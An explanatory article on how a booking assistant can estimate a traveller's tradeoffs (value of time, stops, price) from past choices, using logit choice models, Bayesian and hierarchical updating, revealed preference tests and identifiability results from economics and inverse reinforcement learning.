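# Learning a person's tradeoffs from past bookings and choices

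## What it means to model a person's tradeoffs

Preference learning means estimating how much a person cares about one feature of an option relative to another, based on what they have done and said. For a flight, the features include price, duration, number of stops and departure time. An assistant that repeatedly books travel for the same person can maintain a user model, an estimate of the person's tastes that it keeps between sessions and updates as its record grows. Economists and transport researchers have built statistical models of such choices since the 1970s, mostly to forecast what large groups of people would do. Fitting these models to one traveller and revising the fit after every booking is more recent.

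### One menu and one unknown number

Suppose the assistant finds two flights for a trip. Flight A costs $370 and takes 5 hours. Flight B costs $290 and takes 7 hours. These two options make up the menu, the set of options the traveller could see. A simple way to model the decision is to convert time into money. Let v be the dollar value the traveller places on an hour, and write the full cost of a flight as

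cost = price + v × hours

Flight A then costs 370 + 5v dollars and flight B costs 290 + 7v, where v is what the traveller would pay to save an hour. A is the better deal when 2v is more than 80, so when v is above $40. For someone who values an hour at $20, A comes to $470 and B to $430, so B is better. For someone who values it at $60, A comes to $670 and B to $710, so A is better. Both travellers are choosing correctly between the same flights, and they differ only in v.

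The same arithmetic also works in reverse, so a booking is evidence about v. If the traveller chose carefully and booked A, v is above $40, but it could be $41 or $400.

Most flights differ in more than price and time, so the model needs more terms. In the flight task that Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, use to test language models, each flight is a list of four numbers (departure time, duration, stops, price) and each simulated traveller has four matching weights. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up gives the flight's utility, a score for how good the flight is for that traveller:

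U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

Each w is a tradeoff weight. Only the ratios between the weights affect which flight ranks first, since doubling all four leaves every ranking unchanged. *Online Discrete Choice Models* (Danaf, Becker and colleagues, 2019) fixes the scale by setting the weight on price to −1, which puts every other weight in dollars. The formula is then the earlier one with the sign reversed and more terms added: U = −price − v × hours − s × stops, and so on, where s is what the traveller would pay to avoid a stop.

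With more weights, one booking pins down less. Say A is nonstop and B has one stop. The traveller now prefers A whenever 2v + s is more than 80. Someone at $45 an hour who is indifferent to stops satisfies this, and so does someone at $25 an hour who would pay $35 to avoid one. A later menu in which both flights have one stop would isolate v. (Choices have deeper limits as evidence, which more varied menus do not cure.)

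The weighted sum also makes assumptions about how people decide. It counts the tenth hour in the air the same as the second, and it lets a low enough price make up for anything, so it cannot represent a traveller who will not fly overnight at any price. The modeller can work around these limits by adding features, such as hours beyond the eighth or a yes-or-no marker for overnight flights, but has to think of them first.

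### Choices with some error in them

People do not always take the option that their own weights would rank first. They misread a departure time, or they care about something the model leaves out. The usual repair is the logit choice rule, under which better options are more likely but never certain:

P(choose j) = exp(U_j / σ) / Σ_k exp(U_k / σ)

The sum in the denominator runs over every option on the menu, so the probabilities add up to one. Utility is in dollars here, so the noise scale σ is too. Suppose a traveller has v = $50, and A comes to $620 for them and B to $640. The rule gives a 98% chance of choosing A when σ is $5, 73% when it is $20, and 55% when it is $100. The probabilities depend on the gap between the options relative to σ, so the rule predicts that travellers will often choose the flight with lower utility when two flights are nearly as good as each other, and rarely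 when one is far better.

Danaf and colleagues get the logit probabilities by adding a random error to each option's utility and assuming that the person picks the option with the highest total. They draw the error from the extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve with one long tail. Machine learning researchers often use the same rule with β = 1/σ and call β a rationality parameter. The name is a little unfair, since much of the "error" may be good reasons that the modeller cannot see. Columbia Public Health's *Discrete Choice Model and Analysis* says the error term represents unobserved attributes of the options and the person. It also notes the assumption that the person considered every option on the menu. This is often false on a booking site with eighty results.

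### Learning from a choice

Bayes' rule supplies the step from a choice back to the weights. In words: how much one should believe in a set of weights after seeing a choice is proportional to how much one believed in it before, multiplied by how likely those weights made that choice. In symbols, with w for the weights,

P(w | choice, menu) ∝ P(choice | w, menu) × P(w)

The last term is the prior, or starting guess. The middle term is the likelihood, which the logit rule provides. The left-hand side is the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next choice.

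For example, suppose v can only be $20, $40 or $60, the assistant starts with no idea which, and σ is $20. The traveller first books A from the menu above. On the next trip, the choice is between flight C, which costs $420 and takes 4 hours, and flight D, which costs $300 and takes 6 hours. The break-even value of an hour is $60, and the traveller books D.

| Value of an hour | Starting guess | Chance of booking A | Belief after A | Chance of booking D | Belief after A and D |
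|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 33% | 12% | 8% | 98% | 12% |
| $40 | 33% | 50% | 33% | 88% | 44% |
| $60 | 33% | 88% | 59% | 50% | 44% |

The average estimate goes from $40 to $50 after the first booking, then down to about $46 after the second. The assistant has nearly ruled out $20 but can't yet distinguish between $40 and $60, which seems about right for two bookings.

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) run the same calculation over 624 possible sets of preferences, all equally likely at the start. Their simulated users never make mistakes, so a single choice that doesn't fit a set of preferences rules it out. With real people, one careless booking could then permanently rule out the true weights. The noise scale reduces this risk but slows learning.

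To recommend a flight, the assistant scores each option by its average utility across all the preferences that the person's past choices haven't ruled out. When utility is a weighted sum, this gives the same scores as using the average of each weight.

### Weights and remembered facts

Many assistants keep something simpler, a list of facts such as "prefers aisle seats" or "likes morning flights". These facts take little space to store and are easy for the traveller to check, but they don't show how strong each preference is. An assistant that knows only "prefers aisle seats" can pick an aisle seat when it is free, but can't tell whether the traveller would pay $30 for one or give up a nonstop flight to get one.

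A weight measures how much a feature, such as price or travel time, matters to the traveller. Because weights attach to features instead of particular flights, the estimate of $46 an hour also applies to flights the traveller has never seen. For example, one flight might cost $510 and take 3 hours, while another costs $350 and takes 6 hours. The faster flight costs $160 more and saves three hours, or about $53 per hour. That is more than $46, so the model predicts the traveller will choose the slower one. Danaf and colleagues give this ability to handle new options as a main reason for using choice models in travel. Common recommendation methods treat each configuration as a separate item, which works badly when prices, times and availability keep changing.

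The best-known test of this idea was a forecast of demand for BART, a rail system then under construction in the San Francisco area. In the early 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden surveyed travellers there and estimated how they weighed features such as cost and waiting time. As McFadden recalled in Access Magazine, his team used the results to forecast that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15%. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden adds that his team was partly right for the wrong reasons, because they overestimated both how far people would walk to public transport and how many would keep taking the bus. The result shows that weights can carry over to new options, but it is weaker evidence that each weight was correct. Errors about individuals can also cancel out across a region, which cannot happen for an assistant with one client.

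### What an assistant can observe

A booking is the most reliable signal of a traveller's tradeoffs, because the traveller pays for it. Much of the information is in the options the traveller passed over. One sample menu from Qiu and colleagues has a flight at $100 that takes 10 hours 15 minutes, one at $370 that takes 7 hours 13 minutes, and one at $750 that takes 4 hours 24 minutes. Someone who books the middle flight has paid $270 to save about three hours and declined to pay another $380 to save nearly three more. If this person is indifferent to stops and chose without error, they value an hour at between about $89 and $135. Without the other options, a record of the $370 purchase would be consistent with almost any value of time. An assistant meant to learn from bookings should therefore store menus as well as purchases.

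Coyle and Cunningham, at Trinity College Dublin, designed an early flight assistant that ranks rejected offers by how similar they are to the one the user selects. This shortcut is convenient but risky, because the traveller's second choice may have been the flight least like the first.

Searches show what the traveller thought to ask for before choosing. Filtering for nonstop flights suggests a heavy weight on stops, although some people filter only to shorten a long list. Edits to the assistant's proposals can be better evidence than bookings. If the assistant proposes a 9 a.m. flight and the traveller swaps it for an otherwise similar one at 11 a.m. that costs $40 more, the later departure is probably worth at least $40 to them. Leaving a proposal unchanged is weaker evidence, because it may only mean that the proposal was good enough.

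Most cancellations probably reflect changed plans and have little to do with tradeoffs, unless the traveller rebooks the same trip in another form. Travellers complain after the trip, once they know what a forty-minute connection or a room above a bar is like. They rarely say how much the problem mattered to them, but their complaints can reveal a feature that the model left out, which bookings scored on the old features can't do, however many there are.

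Stated wishes ("I'd rather not change planes") are quick and direct, and they usually name what the person cares about most. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, measured what such remarks add. They paired online workers for a booking game in which one player received weights over eight flight features, hidden from the other player, and described the flight they wanted out of three. The researchers then had models infer the weights and pick the best flight from new sets of three, where guessing would succeed a third of the time. A model that used the words only to identify the flight the player wanted was right 52.8% of the time. One that treated the words as a description of the player's tastes reached 57.8%, and a model that did both reached 59.1%. The descriptions helped most in the early rounds. After that, players tended to repeat themselves,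 while each new flight still gave information about all eight features. Even players who tried to describe their tastes in full left the tradeoffs between features unclear. Because the researchers had assigned the weights, the game shows how people put preferences into words but doesn't test how well they know their own.

### Revealed and stated preference

Economists call a preference inferred from a person's actual choices a revealed preference. A stated preference is one the person reports or shows in a hypothetical choice. Bookings are the clearest example of revealed preferences, while a remark about changing planes expresses a stated one. Surveys can also collect stated preferences. In the 1998 Swissmetro study, which Danaf and colleagues reanalyse, travellers on Swiss trains made nine hypothetical choices between car, train and a proposed high-speed line that no booking record could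 have covered. Stated choices also let the researcher choose the options, but they have no consequences for the respondent, which is the standard reason to trust them less. McFadden came to think that well-structured hypothetical questions greatly improve forecasts for new products.

In 1938 Paul Samuelson set out to free the theory of consumer behaviour "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in Isaac's lecture notes) and to build it on observed choices alone. As Demuynck and Hjertstrand explain in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (2019), someone who takes one bundle of goods when another was affordable reveals a preference for the first, and should not reveal the opposite on another occasion. This test makes no allowance for error. McFadden's choice models, beginning with work such as *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972),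 start from the observation that tastes differ across a population, so people offered the same options may choose differently. The models therefore predict probabilities, and they bring back utility as the quantity to estimate.

### What a lasting model needs

A user model that persists from trip to trip needs a starting guess, a rule for updating it, and a way to tell real changes in preferences from noise. The simplest starting guess is that all weights are equally likely, but this fits real travellers poorly because few of them would pay extra for a longer flight. An assistant with many clients can do better by starting its guess for each new client near the average of the others.

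Bayes' rule is the natural way to update estimates of the weights, but the form given above assumes that the weights never change. It only multiplies likelihoods together, so the order of the evidence makes no difference, and a booking from six years ago counts as much as one from last week. This uses the data efficiently if the traveller's tastes are fixed, but it causes persistent errors if they change.

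Suppose a traveller who has booked the fast, expensive flight ten times now books the slow, cheap one. The booking may be a slip, which the noise scale already allows for. It may also have been for a different sort of trip. Danaf and colleagues point out that the same person can be more or less sensitive to travel time depending on schedule, trip purpose or the weather, and they give each menu its own weights, scattered around the person's average. Or the traveller may have changed jobs and now pays the fare personally, in which case the average has moved and the ten earlier bookings are out of date. The right response ranges from ignoring the booking to relearning the person's tradeoffs, but a single booking can't show which explanation is correct, so the assistant has to wait for more choices or ask.

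## What theory says choices can and cannot reveal

If a traveller never makes mistakes and values every hour at the same amount v, each booking puts a hard limit on v. Booking A at $370 over B at $290 meant paying $80 to save two hours, so v is above $40. Suppose the traveller next takes a 7-hour flight for $320 over a 4-hour one for $500. They have declined to pay $180 to save three hours, so v is below $60. Together, the two bookings put v between $40 and $60 without a prior or a noise scale.

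How far a booking narrows the range depends on the menu's break-even value, which is the price difference divided by the hours saved. A menu that breaks even at $100 an hour would add nothing, because anyone who values an hour at $40 to $60 would take the cheaper flight. One that breaks even at $50 would cut the range in half. With more weights, each booking rules out a region of possible values instead of a stretch of a line, and narrowing the region toward one set of values requires menus with quite different tradeoffs.

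On the third trip, the traveller books a 9-hour flight for $260 over a 6-hour one for $350.

| Booked | Passed over | Price of each hour saved | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| $370, 5 hours | $290, 7 hours | $40 | v is above $40 |
| $320, 7 hours | $500, 4 hours | $60 | v is below $60 |
| $260, 9 hours | $350, 6 hours | $30 | v is below $30 |

No number is both above 40 and below 30, so at least one assumption is wrong.

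### Explaining the third booking

One of the traveller's bookings may have been a mistake. Under the logit choice rule with a noise scale of $20, each booking makes some values of v less likely but doesn't rule them out. The three bookings together are most likely when v is about $30. At that value, the third booking has a probability of about 50%, and the first is the least likely of the three, at 27%. An assistant that dismisses the third booking because it broke the pattern may therefore be dismissing the wrong one.

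The trips may also have had different purposes. If A was for a meeting and the 9-hour flight was for a holiday, the person may have a different value of v for each purpose, and the choices don't contradict each other. Recovering both values is harder when the record doesn't label the trips. Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026) study a similar problem in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, where an analyst sees only the overall choices of a population with a hidden mix of types. They prove that the analyst can recover the mix exactly when the types behave differently enough. If the same logic carries over to one person's trips, work and holiday bookings are hardest to tell apart when they look alike, which is also when confusing them does the least harm.

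Perhaps someone else paid for A, so price mattered less on that trip. This should leave a recognisable pattern. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (Hess, 2026) shows that in a model where income changes how sensitive people are to cost, every willingness to pay changes by the same proportion. An employer paying for the trip should have the same effect. If it makes the traveller half as sensitive to price, it doubles what they would pay to save an hour, avoid a stop or get a better seat. A tight schedule would raise what they would pay to save an hour but leave the other amounts roughly unchanged.

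The traveller may also never have noticed the 6-hour flight, in which case the third booking gives no information about v and the range of $40 to $60 stands. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) warns that inferring preferences directly from choices can give wrong answers when people overlook options. It also describes earlier work in which price changes can separate attention from taste, but only under particular models of how people come to consider an option. *Revealed Attentional Interference* (2026) simulates a chooser with limited attention and five options. In that simulation, an analyst could still establish between five and seven of the ten pairwise preferences on average.

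Finally, the traveller's tastes may have changed for good, which would make the first two bookings out of date.

These explanations predict different choices on the next booking. Suppose the traveller can then save time at $35 an hour. They should take the slower flight if v has always been about $30 or has recently fallen below $30, and the faster one if they overlooked the 6-hour flight. If the earlier trips differed in kind or in who paid, the prediction depends on what sort of trip this is. One more booking will therefore rule out some explanations and leave others.

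### Testing for any stable ranking

The three bookings contradict a constant v, but that does not make them inconsistent. Someone who would pay $60 to avoid the sixth hour of a flight, because a flight longer than five hours runs past dinner, and $25 to avoid any other hour would make all three choices without error. Revealed preference theory provides a test of whether any stable ranking could explain a set of choices, without assuming a weighted sum.

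The classic setting is shopping on a budget. Suppose a hotel night costs $100 and a restaurant dinner $50 in one city, and a traveller spends $400 there on three nights and two dinners. In a second city the prices are reversed, and the traveller spends $400 on two nights and three dinners. In each city, the bundle bought in the other city would have cost only $350. The traveller has therefore chosen each bundle over the other when the other was cheaper, which no stable ranking of the bundles allows.

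The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such reversals. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) defines one purchase as directly revealed preferred to another if the other would have cost no more at the prices when the first was bought. If a chain of these comparisons leads from bundle x to bundle y, GARP rules out the person ever having bought y when x was strictly cheaper.

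Afriat's theorem, from 1967, turns the axiom into a complete test. A set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing utility function with diminishing returns would explain it. To check, one looks for a utility level U and a positive value of money λ for each purchase, such that for every pair of purchases i and j

U_i ≤ U_j + λ_j p_j · (x_i − x_j)

The last term is the extra cost of bundle i at the prices of purchase j, converted into utility. In the hotel example, choosing either city's bundle in the other city would have saved $50, so each utility level would have to be lower than the other, which is impossible. The survey *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) notes that the check is a simple linear programme, so a computer can easily run it on a long record.

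A yes-or-no test can fail people for small errors. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes the usual relaxation, which counts a bundle as rejected only if it cost at most a fraction e of what the person spent. The highest e at which the purchases pass measures how close they are to consistent. In the hotel example it is 350/400, or 0.875, so one can describe the traveller as having wasted up to an eighth of the budget.

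Passing the test means that some utility function fits the choices, but usually a great many do, and the test doesn't show which is the person's. The test may also be very easy to pass. Crawford and Tian measure the share of all possible ways of spending the budgets that would satisfy GARP. In their illustration with two budgets, the share is 0.82 with two goods and about 0.95 with three. They prove that, for a fixed number of purchases, the share approaches one exponentially fast as goods are added. A violation requires spending to be heavily concentrated on particular goods, and few of the possible ways to spend are that concentrated when there are many goods. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces the natural benchmark, a consumer who picks at random from the budget line, back to Gary Becker in 1962. With a handful of trips and many things to spend on, that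 random consumer would nearly always pass.

Flight menus are lists rather than budgets, but one can still check the choices for loops. The three bookings contain none, because no flight appears on two of the menus, and assuming that the traveller prefers the cheaper of two equally long flights doesn't create one. The traveller would therefore pass a consistency test, but the test wouldn't give the assistant a usable value for an hour.

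### What even a long record may leave open

Even if the logit rule correctly describes the traveller's errors, some questions still have no answer, however long the record of choices is.

Under the logit rule, choice probabilities depend only on each weight divided by σ. Doubling σ and every weight, including the weight on price, leaves every probability the same. Choices therefore can't show whether an erratic traveller cares a lot about flights but chooses carelessly, or chooses carefully but doesn't much mind which flight they get. Hess shows that the scale of utility cancels when one divides the weight on time by the weight on cost, so choices can reveal this ratio, v, even though they can't reveal either weight. The assistant needs v to rank flights.

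A wrong guess about the noise can therefore be harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies how to infer a person's goals from their actions. It proves that assuming the wrong noise parameter only scales the inferred preferences and leaves their order intact. But this requires all the weights to be free to scale, and they aren't if the assistant fixes the price weight at −1 and also guesses σ. Suppose someone with v = $50 and σ = $100 books A over B 55% of the time. An assistant that assumes σ is $20 will infer v = $42 from that 55%, and more bookings from the same menu will only increase its confidence in $42. It can avoid this error by estimating σ together with v, which requires menus with different break-even values.

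The logit rule also treats a 55–45 split as a sign that two options are nearly equal in value, but the options may instead be hard to compare, such as a cheap flight with a tight connection and an expensive one at an awkward hour. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) develops a test for this and finds that differences in taste between people explain the apparent departures from the simpler account well, without assuming that the options are hard to compare. For a single traveller, the first thing to check would be whether differences between trips explain the split.

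Choices also cannot separate the values of features that always vary together. On a route where the nonstop flight takes five hours and every one-stop flight takes seven, bookings can reveal only the sum 2v + s, where s is again what the traveller would pay to avoid a stop. If that sum is $80, the traveller could value an hour at $40 and avoiding a stop at nothing, an hour at $25 and avoiding a stop at $30, or an hour at nothing and avoiding a stop at $80. All three possibilities predict the same bookings on this route, so more bookings there would not distinguish them. On a route where the stop adds five hours, however, the traveller would pay $200, $155 or $80 extra for the nonstop flight, respectively.

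Choices don't reveal how much a person values options they were never offered. If saving an hour has never cost more than $60 and the traveller has always taken the faster flight, v could be $61 or $600. If a company portal hides business class, the traveller's bookings don't show how much they value it. An assistant that decides which options to show can create the same gap. Being wrong about which options the person had is worse. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues in which such mistakes sometimes led to catastrophically wrong inferences.

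### Choosers who are mistaken, tempted or still learning

So far the traveller has known the facts. Suppose instead that they wrongly believe changing planes in a certain country requires a visa. They will keep paying more for other routes, and a model that treats them as well informed will give that country's airports a negative weight, as if the traveller disliked them. That weight will predict the traveller's bookings well until they learn that no visa is needed.

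*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a model that infers people's beliefs and temptations as well as their tastes. In its simulations, people walk through a small grid of streets to get lunch at one of two donut stores, a vegetarian cafe or a noodle shop. One person takes a longer route to the cafe, perhaps to avoid the donut store on the shorter route, or perhaps because they were heading for the noodle shop and didn't know it was closed. A model that allows for both explanations must divide probability between them.

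Evans and colleagues represent temptation by dividing a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd, where a larger k means more impatience. A nearby donut can then outweigh a better lunch further off, even for someone who set out for the better lunch. Some of the simulated people foresee this and plan around it. In one example, a person eats at the donut store twice and at the cafe once. A model without temptation infers that the person prefers donuts. The model with temptation gives a 0.59 probability that they prefer the cafe, because the detour on the way there looks like an effort to avoid the donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% (±7 points) agreed. Both numbers are close to an even split, and the character was made up, so no one could check its true tastes. Still, the example shows that the option someone chooses most often need not be the one they prefer.

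Recent theory suggests that wrong beliefs make it hard in general to infer people's tastes from their choices. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) studies people who decide how much to find out before choosing. If their starting beliefs may be wrong, an analyst can identify their tastes only weakly, and only with strong added conventions. A much stronger result holds if the analyst assumes that the beliefs are not too far off.

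People may also still be finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who improves with experience, so that their average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero. When the options stay the same, an observer can learn which is best for this person by guessing whatever they chose last time. But the paper proves that no method can guarantee learning how strong the preferences are from this assumption alone. Learning that requires a more specific assumption, that the person chooses by a noisy rule like the logit, using estimates of their own tastes that converge on the truth. If a new traveller tries several kinds of flight and settles on nonstop ones, the weaker assumption supports offering more nonstop flights, but not estimating what the traveller would pay when the nonstop fare goes up.

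Even a careful choice may not reveal a preference, because the person may not have one if the options are too different for either to be better. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) gives the example of choosing Lisbon over Barcelona.

### Why behaviour and simplicity are not enough

All of these models specify in advance what kinds of mistake a person can make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without doing so. They split a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill and bias. The observer knows the person's complete behaviour π, meaning what they would do in every situation, and looks for a pair that satisfies

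p(R) = π

Every reward function passes this test. For any R, there is a planner that ignores R and produces π regardless. Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones, so Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of each pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Three absurd explanations then do very well:

- The person wants nothing, and their planner produces π whatever the reward.
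- The person's only want is to do exactly what they do, and they are perfectly rational.
- The person wants to do anything except what they do, and they always choose the worst option.

Any explanation has to contain the behaviour, and these three contain almost nothing else, so they are close to the shortest possible. A realistic explanation has to describe human biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include the size of these effects and their causes. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that the realistic explanation is longer than the absurd ones, but they prove only that the absurd ones are short.

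Flights illustrate their other result. Suppose a traveller values an hour at $50 and books well. Reversing both the tastes and the planning gives a second traveller, who wants to waste money and time but is hopeless at it. The two make the same booking from every possible menu, so more data can't tell them apart. Their descriptions are also almost equally long, so preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help either.

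The argument is convincing against an assistant that tries to learn from bookings without any starting assumptions. It is much less worrying for one that assumes people would rather pay less for the same flight, since that rules out the backwards traveller. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. They call such starting points normative assumptions and think a small set of them might be enough, but the set has to come from outside the data. The difficulty returns in more ordinary cases. A traveller who buys insurance with every ticket may value the cover or may never have noticed the ticked box. Assuming that people like low prices doesn't settle which explanation is right, and sensible people could disagree about it.

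### What assumptions, menus and other signals add

Researchers most often respond by assuming that people's errors take a particular form. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that an observer can then recover the reward function up to a constant, which has no effect on choices, if people follow a known noisy rule and the observer sees them act on the same preferences in sufficiently different environments.

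Skalse and Abate prove that even a slight error in the assumed rule, about how people discount the future or what their actions lead to, can make the inferred reward function almost unrelated to the true one. These are worst cases over every possible reward function. A booking assistant is probably at less risk than the theorems suggest, because it only considers weighted sums of a few flight features, and picking from a list takes little planning. The risk is greater for decisions spread over time, such as whether to wait for a fare to drop.

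A person's mistakes can even help an observer learn what they value. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give an example in which two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person walks away whatever their tastes, so the observer learns nothing about those tastes, but an overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they value more. The observer can learn from this choice only with the right model of the person's bias.

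Another reply is to vary the menus. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish ambiguity that is only a matter of units, like the scale of utility, from ambiguity that arises because the observer has seen too few situations. They show that an observer who can choose the situations can remove the second kind quickly. For example, if the traveller makes no errors, a menu whose options break even at the midpoint of the remaining range for v halves that range, so five menus shrink it from $20 to about 60 cents. Real fares rarely break even at the midpoint, and errors slow the narrowing. Varied menus do separate the value of an hour from the value of a stop, but they don't help identify the backwards traveller, whose bookings match on every menu.

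How long a person takes to choose may also help reveal their tradeoffs. In the drift diffusion model from psychology, a person gathers evidence about two options until the evidence for one reaches a threshold, which happens sooner when the options differ more in value. Without response times, the model reduces to the logit rule. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, applied the drift diffusion model to an experiment in which people chose between money sooner and money later. They estimated each person's preferences from 100 choices and predicted 40 others with an average error of 6%. Including response times improved the predictions and changed the estimated tradeoff, making people appear more patient.

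Response times seem most useful where choices are least informative. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) argues this for strong preferences, since someone who picks the same option every time doesn't show how much they prefer it. According to *Time is Knowledge* (2024), response times can also help recover what people would have chosen without a default or other framing that pushed them one way. But response times on a booking page are hard to interpret, because a traveller who takes ten minutes may be torn between two flights or may be on the phone.

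*Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) uses survey answers about hypothetical choices to correct for hidden influences on real ones. The method allows the answers to be biased, as long as they reflect the same hidden influences. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat nearly everything a person does in response to a machine, including making comparisons, correcting it and switching it off, as a choice from an implied set of options. A modeller can then use Bayes' rule to learn from a traveller's edit to a proposed itinerary in the same way as from a booking. The modeller has to decide what the implied options were, which is often far from obvious.

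Response times and survey answers are behaviour too, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to them as well. They are still useful in practice because each relies on its own assumption, and when two signals with different assumptions give the same v, both assumptions become more believable.

### Choosing something and endorsing it

A person can also choose freely, with full information, and still wish they had chosen differently. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host may make things worse by concluding that the guest wants more.

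Their model concerns people scrolling through posts or videos. Each user has an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2. While system 2 is interested, an item gives it an average value b, against the value W of doing something else. After each item, system 2 wants to continue with probability q. Once it has had enough, system 1 can still carry the user on to the next item, with probability p each time. For anyone who chooses to visit at all, this gives

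expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit to system 2 = (b − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

When b is 2 and W is 1, a user with p at 0 and q at 8/9 has an average session of nine items and a net benefit of 9. If p and q are both 0.8, the average session is also nine items, but the net benefit is only 1, because the user wants to leave during four of the nine. A platform that records only session length can't tell these users apart. If it keeps making its content more tempting without making it better, sessions lengthen until the net benefit reaches zero, and then the user quits the platform altogether.

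Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the real ones. They say openly that this is a choice of perspective, and it is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Buying a flight takes more thought than watching one more video, so impulse probably plays a smaller part. But a traveller may keep booking the 6 a.m. flight because the $40 saving is on the screen and the early start is weeks away, and regret it every time. An assistant with an accurate model of their bookings would keep recommending 6 a.m. flights. It would have to ask them after the trip whether they would book the same flight again to find out that they would rather not.

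## Statistical methods that update one person's weights

To learn one person's tastes, travel researchers assume that a flight's utility is a weighted sum of its features and that errors follow the logit choice rule. Even with both assumptions, a few bookings can lead to quite different estimates, depending on the starting guess.

In two of the earlier bookings, a traveller chose flight A ($370, 5 hours) over flight B ($290, 7 hours), and then a 7-hour flight at $320 over a 4-hour one at $500. Suppose v, the value of an hour, can only be $20, $50 or $100, each equally likely at first, and the noise scale is $40. A $40 difference in full cost then counts as one unit in the logit formula.

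For someone who values time at $50 an hour, the full cost is $620 for A and $640 for B. The $20 gap is half a unit, so the chance of booking A is 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or 0.62. The same calculation gives 0.27 for someone at $20 an hour and 0.95 for someone at $100. Dividing each chance by their total, 1.84, gives new beliefs of 0.15 for $20, 0.34 for $50 and 0.52 for $100. In the same order, the chances of the second booking are 0.95, 0.68 and 0.05. Multiplying them by the beliefs and rescaling gives 0.35, 0.58 and 0.06.

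| Value of an hour | Equal starting guess | After A | After both | Guess from other clients | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| $50 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| $100 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Average | $57 | $71 | $43 | $37 | $35 |

The last two columns repeat the calculation for an assistant whose other clients mostly value an hour at about $20. The bookings are the same, but the final estimate is $8 lower.

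### Borrowing from other travellers

Hierarchical Bayes takes the starting guess from other clients' choices, by fitting each person's weights together with the distribution of weights across the population.

The result is easiest to see if one pretends that each trip shows exactly what an hour was worth to the traveller on that trip. Let μ be the population average, b the standard deviation between people, and w the standard deviation from trip to trip for the same person. After M trips with an average of m,

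estimate = (μ/b² + M × m/w²) / (1/b² + M/w²)

The traveller's own trips get a share M / (M + w²/b²) of the weight, and the population average gets the rest. Suppose μ is $40, b is $20, w is $40, and this traveller's trips average $70.

| Trips | Weight on the traveller's own trips | Estimate | Remaining uncertainty (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $40 | $20 |
| 1 | 20% | $46 | $18 |
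| 4 | 50% | $55 | $14 |
| 12 | 75% | $62.50 | $10 |
| 36 | 90% | $67 | $6 |

Statisticians call the pull towards $40 shrinkage. It lowers the average error across travellers but raises it for people with unusual tastes. Someone who would pay $150 an hour will get recommendations meant for a more ordinary traveller until their record grows. The pull is weaker when a person's trips resemble each other. If w were $20, a single trip would already get half the weight.

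Real bookings move the estimate more slowly than this, because each booking only suggests whether v is above or below the menu's break-even value. Also, few travellers make 36 bookings in a short time.

### A system with three levels

Danaf and colleagues built a full system on this idea, with weights at three levels. The population has an average for each weight and a covariance matrix, which describes how much people differ and which differences go together. Each individual has their own averages, and their weights for each menu vary around those averages.

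No simple formula gives all of these numbers at once. The system therefore uses Gibbs sampling, which draws a random value for one group of unknowns at a time, choosing values that are plausible given the current values of the others. One round has five steps:

1. Draw the population averages, given the current averages of all the individuals.
2. Draw the spread between people, based on how far the individuals' averages lie from the population's.
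3. Draw the spread within people, based on how far the menu weights lie from each individual's averages. Everyone shares one such spread, because most people make too few choices to estimate their own.
4. Draw each individual's averages using the shrinkage formula, with the current menu weights in place of the M trips.
5. Draw the weights for each menu. The system proposes new weights and tends to keep them if they make the person's actual choice more likely without straying far from that person's averages.

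Only the fifth step uses the choices directly, and the other four pass that information up to the individual and population levels. After many thousands of rounds, the draws approximate the posterior distribution. Danaf and colleagues average their predictions over the draws because predicting from a single best estimate leads to overconfidence.

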